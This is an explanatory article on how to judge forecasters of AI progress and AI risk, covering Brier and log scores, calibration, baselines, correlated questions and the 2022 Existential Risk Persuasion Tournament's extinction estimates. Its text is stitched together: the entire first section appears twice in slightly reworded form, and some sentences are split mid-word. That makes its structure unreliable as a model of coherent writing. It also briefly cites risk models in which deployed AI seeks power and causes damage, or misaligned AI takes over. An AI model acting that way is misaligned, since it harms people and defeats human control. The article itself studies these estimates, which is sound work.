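# How accurate are the people who put numbers on AI progress and AI risk?

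## What would show that a forecaster has skill?

Researchers name the year in which they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match people at most work. Company leaders and commentators give a percentage chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Forecasting platforms and paid panels estimate the probability of narrower events, such as an AI system passing a certain test by December. These numbers are judgements, and people differ a good deal in how well they judge probabilities. Since at least 1950, statisticians, meteorologists and psychologists have worked on telling good probability forecasts from bad ones, and the methods they built for weather and politics also work on AI, up to a point.

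A *capability forecast* is a probability or number for what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as the best score any system will reach on a benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare their systems). A *risk estimate* is a probability that AI will cause a stated harm, such as human extinction, by a given date. Capability forecasts can often be checked within a few years. A probability of extinction by 2100 may not be checkable until 2100, and if extinction happens, no one will be left to check it. The same person often supplies both kinds of number, but a good record on benchmark forecasts does not by itself show that their extinction estimate is accurate.

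The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and collected both kinds of number from 169 people. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Other numbers come from surveys of AI researchers, from public platforms such as Metaculus, and from interviews and essays in which someone names a figure. Figures from interviews and essays often can't be scored because they lack a date or a test that a third party could apply. Checkable questions are also hard to write. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled because of ambiguity or other faults.

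### Scoring a probability

One can measure a forecaster's accuracy by how far their probabilities are from the outcomes, averaged over many questions, because a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens.

The most common measure is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, and square the result. A forecast of 70% on an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; had the event failed to happen, it would score 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that one famous series of tournaments used this original version, so it pays to check before comparing.)

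The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and correct, and it becomes more negative as that probability gets smaller. Many authors drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty.

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Owen, answer five questions about whether the best AI system will pass a set score on some benchmark by the end of the year.

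| Benchmark | Mark passed? | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | Yes | 30% | 3% |

Both land on the correct side of 50% four times out of five, so counting hits cannot separate them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a count records only which side of the threshold a probability falls on, so 51% and 99% count the same.

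The two scores do separate Ruth and Owen, and they disagree about who did better.

| Average over five questions | Ruth | Owen | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.250 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.619 | −0.753 | −0.693 |

Owen wins on the Brier score because he was bold and mostly right. On the log score he does worse than Ruth, and worse even than someone who always says 50%. The whole difference comes from the fifth question, where he gave 3% to something that happened. The Brier penalty for a miss is at most 1, so four good answers can make up for it. The log penalty for that answer is 3.5, and it would have been infinite if he had forecast 0%.

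Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to fit the use. Of the two large public platforms they mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. For someone deciding whether to trust a "3%" forecast of a disaster, Owen's fifth answer is probably the most informative entry in the table.

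The two scores do share one property, which explains why forecasters use them at all: both are *proper*, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a person believes the chance is q and reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. So a person who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

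That leftover term, q(1 − q), makes forecasters' records hard to compare because it depends on the questions. It is the score that even a perfect forecaster should expect, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 39 highly rated forecasters and 500 members of the public answer questions from a set of 200. They scored some of the answers against the crowd's latest estimate because the outcome was still open. The highly rated group's median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. Someone who said "5%" for every event on a list where each had a 5% chance would expect about half the better group's score, without any insight into the individual events.

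*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions on rare events. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who is clueless about the rare events but moderately good on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, which is the better score. If catastrophes are rare, a forecaster can therefore have a good average Brier score and still know nothing about the risk they are estimating.

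### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, events to which they give 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on. To check this, one gathers all the forecasts near 70% and counts how many of the events happened. This takes more forecasts than people tend to assume. If a forecaster's "70%" events really happen only half the time, there is still about a one in six chance that seven or more out of ten will happen, which would make the forecaster look calibrated.

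A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred of those events happens. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% events happened, but anyone placing a bet would rather have her forecasts. She also has a lower (better) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the flat 1% forecast.

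Forecasting skill includes *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A record that shows only calibration doesn't show this ability. Someone who gives every AI milestone the same probability, the historical average for such milestones, may be well calibrated but no help in deciding which one to prepare for.

Many forecasts about AI are ranges ("between 60% and 85% on this benchmark"), which need a slightly different check. *Coverage* is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. If a forecaster is 80% confident in each range, coverage should be about 80%.

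Experts can be overconfident in their forecasts. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and clinicians, to forecast four figures about the COVID-19 pandemic at the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each figure, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. Only 36% of the ranges for UK deaths contained it, and the shares for the other three figures were 40%, 42% and 57%. The median expert expected 30,000 UK deaths, and the actual count was 75,346.

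The 2,086 laypeople in the same survey did much worse, with coverage between 8% and 20%. The experts did know more than the public, but their ranges would still have badly misled a reader who took them at face value. Simply widening the ranges would not fix this, because a range from zero deaths to the whole population always contains the truth. Coverage has to be judged together with the width of the ranges, much as calibration has to be judged together with discrimination.

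### Better than what?

Ruth's 0.212 says little until one knows what an effortless answer would have scored. That effortless answer is the *baseline*, and the usual way to compare with it is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small study of Covid forecasts by public health practitioners in England, the baseline was a rational person with no information. The best participant scored 0.88 and the worst −0.33.

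Against the "always 50%" rule, Ruth's skill on the Brier score is 0.15 and Owen's is 0.23. But that rule is weak, and for AI there are at least two more natural ones. "No change" assumes that things stay as they are, which here means answering all five questions with a certain no. AI reached three of the marks, so this rule scores a poor 0.6, and against it both forecasters look excellent, with skill around 0.65. "Continue the trend" extends each benchmark's past growth. If it had given 80%, 90%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would score 0.108, and with the same forecasts as before, Ruth's skill would drop to about −1 and Owen's to about −0.8.

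A claim that a forecaster showed skill is incomplete without the baseline, and it is easy to choose a flattering one. Predicting "no change" is easy to beat on benchmark questions in a year of rapid progress, but very hard to beat on questions about dramatic events, which mostly don't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute was right to compare the XPT's participants with both "no change" and trend extrapolation. A forecaster who does worse than trend extrapolation may still know a great deal about AI, but a reader who wants the number would have got a more accurate one by extending the trend.

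Forecasters can also be compared with other people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) separates three claims that enthusiasts often conflate: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. The reviewers are 99% confident in the first claim and 95% confident in the second. They found surprisingly few studies of the third, and many of those were poor.

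### How many questions are enough?

Owen's record depends on one question. If the fifth mark had not fallen, his Brier score would have been 0.004, which is close to perfect, and Ruth's would have been 0.132. Five questions are too few to settle anything, and discouragingly, a much larger number can also be too few.

A simulation in the Metaculus Journal compared a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with forecasters whose probabilities had random noise added. All answered the same questions, and the author ran the contest a thousand times. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in ability, the usual statistical test detected the gap less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. FutureSearch, which has a commercial interest in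 the subject, estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

The simulation also assumed that the questions were independent, but questions about AI are not. Someone who expects progress to slow will tend to guess too low on mathematics, coding and reading comprehension if progress speeds up instead. Ten such misses, or ten such hits, are closer to one result counted ten times than to ten separate results.

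Medical statisticians met this problem in trials that enrol whole clinics, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, describe the extreme case: if all the patients in a clinic were identical, measuring a second one would add nothing. For cases in between there is a formula. If n errors all have the same correlation r with one another, their average varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as it would if they were independent. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives this factor as the amount by which a trial must enlarge its sample. Turned round, it tells how many independent questions a set of n is really worth:

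effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The XPT has resolved 38 questions so far. If r is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 37 × 0.3 = 12.1, and 38 divided by 12.1 is about 3.1, so the 38 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help much, because as n grows the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which here is about 3.3.

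The 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Littenberg and MacLean found a median correlation of only 0.0185 across the 112 characteristics they measured in their clinics, and at that value 38 questions would still count as about 23 independent ones. Using a single r for the whole set also gives too low a count for a tournament like the XPT, whose resolved questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. If the 38 questions fell into four unrelated subjects of equal size, with an r of 0.3 within each, they would count as about 11. But only the AI questions help show who understands AI progress, and for those a high r seems more plausible to me than a low one.

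## What would show that a forecaster has skill?

Researchers name the year in which they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match people at most work. Company leaders and commentators give a percentage chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Forecasting platforms and paid panels put probabilities on narrower questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by December. These numbers are judgements, and people differ a good deal in how well they judge probabilities. Statisticians, meteorologists and psychologists have worked since at least 1950 on telling good probability forecasts from bad ones. The methods they built for weather and politics also work for AI, within limits.

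A *capability forecast* is a probability or number for what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as the best score any system will reach on a benchmark (a standard test that developers use to compare their systems). A *risk estimate* is a probability that AI will cause a stated harm, up to human extinction, by a given date. Capability forecasts can often be checked within a few years. An estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 may not be checkable until 2100, and nobody would be alive to score it if extinction occurred. The same person often makes both kinds of prediction, so readers may be tempted to treat a good record on benchmarks as evidence that the person's extinction estimate is accurate.

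The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected both kinds of number from 169 people. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Other numbers come from surveys of AI researchers, public platforms such as Metaculus, and interviews and essays. Figures from interviews and essays often can't be scored because they lack a date or a test that a third party could apply. Checkable questions are also hard to write. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled because of ambiguity or other faults.

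### Scoring a probability

We can score a forecaster by measuring how far each probability was from the outcome and averaging this distance over many questions. We need the average because a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens.

The most common measure is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, and square the result. A forecast of 70% on an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; had the event failed to happen, it would score 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that one famous series of tournaments used this original version, so it pays to check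 before comparing.)

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and correct, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. Many authors drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty.

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Owen, answer five questions, each about whether the best AI system will pass a given score on some benchmark by the end of the year.

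| Benchmark | Mark passed? | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | Yes | 30% | 3% |

Both land on the correct side of 50% four times out of five, so counting hits cannot distinguish them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a count considers only which side of the threshold a probability falls on, so it treats 51% and 99% the same.

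The two scores do separate Ruth and Owen, and they disagree about who did better.

| Average over five questions | Ruth | Owen | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.250 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.619 | −0.753 | −0.693 |

Owen wins on the Brier score because he was bold and mostly right. On the log score he loses to Ruth, and even to someone who says 50% every time, because on the fifth question he gave 3% to something that happened. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, so four good forecasts can make up for one miss. The log penalty for his 3% forecast is 3.5, and it would have been infinite if he had said 0%.

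The choice of score should depend on its use, because different scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Of the two public platforms they mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Owen's fifth answer is probably the most informative entry in the table for someone deciding whether to trust a "3%" on a disaster.

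Both scores are *proper*, which means that nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a person believes the chance is q and reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the reported probability. The first term reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals q. So a person who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

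The leftover term, q(1 − q), makes forecasters' records hard to compare because it depends on the questions. It is the score to expect from a forecaster who knows the true chance of an event and nothing more, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. It scored some answers against the crowd's latest estimate because the outcome was still open. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. Someone who said "5%" for every event on a list where each had a 5% chance would expect about half the superforecasters' score, without any insight into the individual events.

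*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions on rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who is clueless about the rare events but moderately good on the coin tosses gets about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. If catastrophes are rare, a forecaster can therefore have a good average Brier score and still know nothing about the catastrophes that a risk estimate concerns.

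### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events to which they give 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One can check this by collecting all their forecasts near 70% and counting how many came true. This takes more forecasts than people tend to assume. If a forecaster's "70%" events really happen only half the time, there is still about a one in six chance that seven or more out of ten will happen, and the record would not show that the forecaster was overconfident.

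A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope, with a separate question about each cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, since one in five of her "10%" events came true. Yet anyone placing a bet would rather have her list, and her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the flat 1%.

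A skilled forecaster also shows *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Calibration alone doesn't demonstrate this. Someone who gives every AI milestone the historical average for such milestones may be well calibrated but no help in deciding which one to prepare for.

Many forecasts about AI are ranges, such as "between 60% and 85% on this benchmark". One way to check these is *coverage*, the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a forecaster is 80% confident in each range, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true value.

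Knowledgeable people can be overconfident in their forecasts. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and clinicians, for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts forecast four figures about the pandemic at the end of that year, giving for each a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The true figure fell within 36% of the ranges for UK deaths, and within 40%, 42% and 57% of the ranges for the other three figures. The median forecast for UK deaths was 30,000, and the actual count was 75,346.

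The 2,086 laypeople in the same survey did much worse, with coverage between 8% and 20%. So the experts did know more than the public, but a reader who took their ranges at face value would still have gone badly wrong. Wider ranges alone would not solve this, because a range from zero deaths to the whole population always contains the truth. Coverage is therefore meaningful only when considered together with the width of the ranges.

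### Better than what?

Ruth's 0.212 is hard to read until one knows what an effortless answer would have scored. That effortless answer is the *baseline*, and the usual way to compare with it is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small study of public health practitioners in England during the Covid pandemic, the baseline was a rational person with no information. The best participant scored 0.88 and the worst −0.33.

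Against the "always 50%" rule, Ruth's skill on the Brier score is 0.15 and Owen's is 0.23. But that is a weak rule, and for AI there are at least two more natural ones. "No change" assumes that things stay as they are, which here means answering no to all five questions. Three of the marks were reached, so this rule scores a very poor 0.6, and both forecasters look excellent against it, with skill between 0.6 and 0.7. "Continue the trend" extends each benchmark's past growth. If it had given 80%, 90%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would score 0.108, and the same forecasts would give Ruth a skill of about −1 and Owen about −0.8.

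A claim that somebody "showed skill" is therefore incomplete without the baseline, and it is easy to choose one that makes the forecaster look good. In a year of rapid progress, a prediction of "no change" is trivial to beat on benchmark questions, but it is very hard to beat on questions about dramatic events, most of which don't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute rightly compared the XPT's participants with both "no change" and trend extrapolation. A forecaster who loses to trend extrapolation may know a great deal about AI, but readers could have got a more accurate number by extending the trend themselves.

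Other people can also serve as the baseline. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the evidence for three claims that enthusiasts tend to conflate: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. The review gives the first claim a 99% probability and the second 95%. It reports surprisingly few studies of the third and judges their quality to be lacking.

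### How many questions are enough?

Owen's record depends on one question. If the fifth mark had not fallen, his Brier score would have been 0.004, which is nearly perfect, and Ruth's would have been 0.132. Five questions are too few to show who has skill, and, discouragingly, even a much larger set can be too small.

A simulation in the Metaculus Journal, run a thousand times, compared a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with rivals who report the true probability plus random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in ability, the usual statistical test detected the gap less than half the time. Over 50 questions, a rival whose probabilities missed the true ones by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting systems, estimates that telling a good forecaster from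 a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

The simulation also assumed that the questions were independent, but questions about AI are not. Someone who expects progress to slow will guess too low on mathematics, coding and reading comprehension all at once if progress speeds up instead. Ten misses or ten hits of this sort therefore count for little more than one.

Medical statisticians met this problem in trials that enrol whole clinics, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, describe the extreme case: if all the patients in a clinic were identical, measuring a second one would add nothing. For cases in between there is a formula. If n errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r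 times what it would be if they were independent. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives this factor as the amount by which a trial must enlarge its sample. Turned round, it tells how many independent questions a set of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The XPT has resolved 38 questions so far. If r is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 37 × 0.3 = 12.1, and 38 divided by 12.1 is about 3.1, so the 38 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, because as n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

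The 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Littenberg and MacLean found a median correlation of only 0.0185 across the 112 characteristics they measured in their clinics, and at that value 38 questions would still count as about 23. Using a single r for the whole set also gives too low a count for a tournament like the XPT, whose resolved questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. If 38 questions were split equally among four unrelated subjects, with r at 0.3 within each, they would count as roughly eleven. But only the AI questions help show who understands AI progress, and among those a high r is more plausible than a low one.

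When questions are correlated, a forecaster can also win by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest set in September 2024, with many questions that depend on the coming US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while one who assumes a particular winner has a fair chance of finishing either far ahead of the field or far behind it. Honest forecasts get the best score on average under a proper scoring rule, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of winning a prize for first place. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to win rather than to be accurate. Many forecasts about AI similarly depend on the pace of progress. If a forecaster assumes a particular pace and is right about it, many of their other forecasts will also be right, so a long list of correct forecasts is some evidence of skill, but much less than it appears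 to be.

### What a superforecaster is

The best evidence that lasting forecasting skill exists comes from tournaments that the research wing of the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) list some of the topics the questions covered, including the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea, the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and the spillover from Syria's civil war. Some of these researchers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers, scored them with the Brier rule, and won every year. Each year the project placed its most accurate 2% in elite teams, and these people were the original superforecasters. The term still refers to people with a top record in roughly this kind of tournament.

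If the top 2% had been lucky, they should have slid back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not, two years in a row and over hundreds of questions, which is hard to explain by luck. But this result does not isolate individual talent, because promotion changed their working conditions, and Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters in teams did better than those working alone in all four years. The English public health study found hardly any correlation between a person's results in its two rounds, but only nine people took part in both, too few to show much either way.

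A superforecaster who joins a tournament on AI has a scored record of forecasting short-run world events, while a domain expert, whom the organisers chose for knowledge of the subject, may have none. The superforecaster's skill may not carry over to AI, so it has to be tested there.

### Skill that failed a test and skill that never took one

If a forecaster has answered 1,000 varied questions about technology and has a skill score of zero against the trend, readers know that the trend will do just as well. They have no such evidence about the skill of someone who puts 20% on an AI catastrophe by 2050 but has never made a forecast that anyone could score. The missing record doesn't discredit the 20%, but readers shouldn't trust it as they would a tested forecaster's estimate, and can only judge it by the reasoning behind it.

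Most real cases are harder to interpret. A tournament may resolve only a few dozen questions, and a finding of no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that neither has an edge. In the Metaculus simulation, even a perfect forecaster with 100 independent questions and a clearly weaker rival failed the significance test more often than not. With the equivalent of three, or eleven, independent questions, a test will miss most real differences, so it will usually find "no difference" whether or not the skill is there.

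A person can also have a long record on one kind of question and none on another. If Owen went on to answer hundreds of benchmark questions and was less accurate than the trend, that would be a strong reason to doubt his next benchmark forecast. It would be a reason to doubt his estimate of the probability of extinction only if both judgements draw on the same ability, and we can't tell that from his benchmark scores.

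## Where do the numeric estimates of AI risk come from, and how far apart are they?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a published probability of one is always somebody's judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts fall back on best guesses because they have so little empirical evidence to go on. ("P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe.)

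The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the first four in its overview of the XPT's AI forecasts. Carlsmith gave 65% to people being able to build sufficiently advanced AI systems by 2070, and 80% to there being strong incentives to deploy them. He gave 40% to it being much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking ones that do, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. The product of these four is about 14%, and his estimate for an outright existential catastrophe, after the remaining steps, is 5%.

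A chain like this lets readers see where they disagree, but small changes to its figures compound. Few people could say confidently whether the third figure should be 40% or 50%, yet adding ten percentage points to each of the four figures raises the product from 14% to 25%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 6%.

The other published estimates on the institute's list range from a 0.0005% chance of extinction by 2120 to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe by the same year. Ord's definition is broader because it includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but that seems unlikely to explain a 20,000-fold difference.

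### The 2022 tournament

The XPT was designed to get better estimates by choosing the participants, paying them and making them argue. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them on AI. The other experts specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risks, or in long-run risks generally. From June to October 2022, participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments that another team had written up.

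The institute offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Dates after 2030 were too far off for it to pay for accuracy, so for those it used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they earned more if those predictions were close. This rewards people for understanding the other side's view, but not directly for being right about extinction.

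The overview gives these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Extinction" means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
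| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, so the relative gap is largest for the earliest date.

Answers also varied very widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The 88 superforecasters did not all give answers close to their median of around a third of one percent. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the institute's team says superforecasters' answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from exactly zero to 21.9%. For 2100, their highest answer was roughly 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

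Not all forecasters with good records agree with the XPT's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, based on estimates from 13 members. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.13% above, because a takeover need not kill anyone and the group assumed that no other catastrophe comes first. But the gap is large enough that the two groups would probably still disagree if they answered the same question.

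### Why debate moved so few people

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade others. Some of the reasons may be practical. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting their own reasoning by the time it came. They also recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one wanted live calls instead of comment threads. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

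In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because the outcome would never embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is suggestive, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The pattern also concerns the worried participants, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters held to their views.

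People's general outlook also seems to affect their estimates. Those who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too, which would be surprising if the AI estimates rested only on evidence about AI. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern.

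Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts was about what advanced AI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. These medians cover only the people who answered the later survey, and the later question covered extinction from any cause.

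Both sides already knew each other's arguments about whether AI could kill everyone, and no fact available in 2022 could have settled the disagreement. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. The other side answered that AI could use engineered pathogens, or technology nobody has thought of yet, and might need to succeed only once.

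### Eight weeks with people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. The institute brought together 11 "concerned" people, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

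| Median estimate | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. The project's value is in what it found about why they disagreed. The concerned group's median fell only modestly, and partly because of outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

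Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute had hoped to explain the gap by finding *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. But people can expect a crux to move them only so far, because their estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would drop to 6.2% if it did. For the average to stay at 25%, she has to rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, so the more likely result would move her by less than five points.

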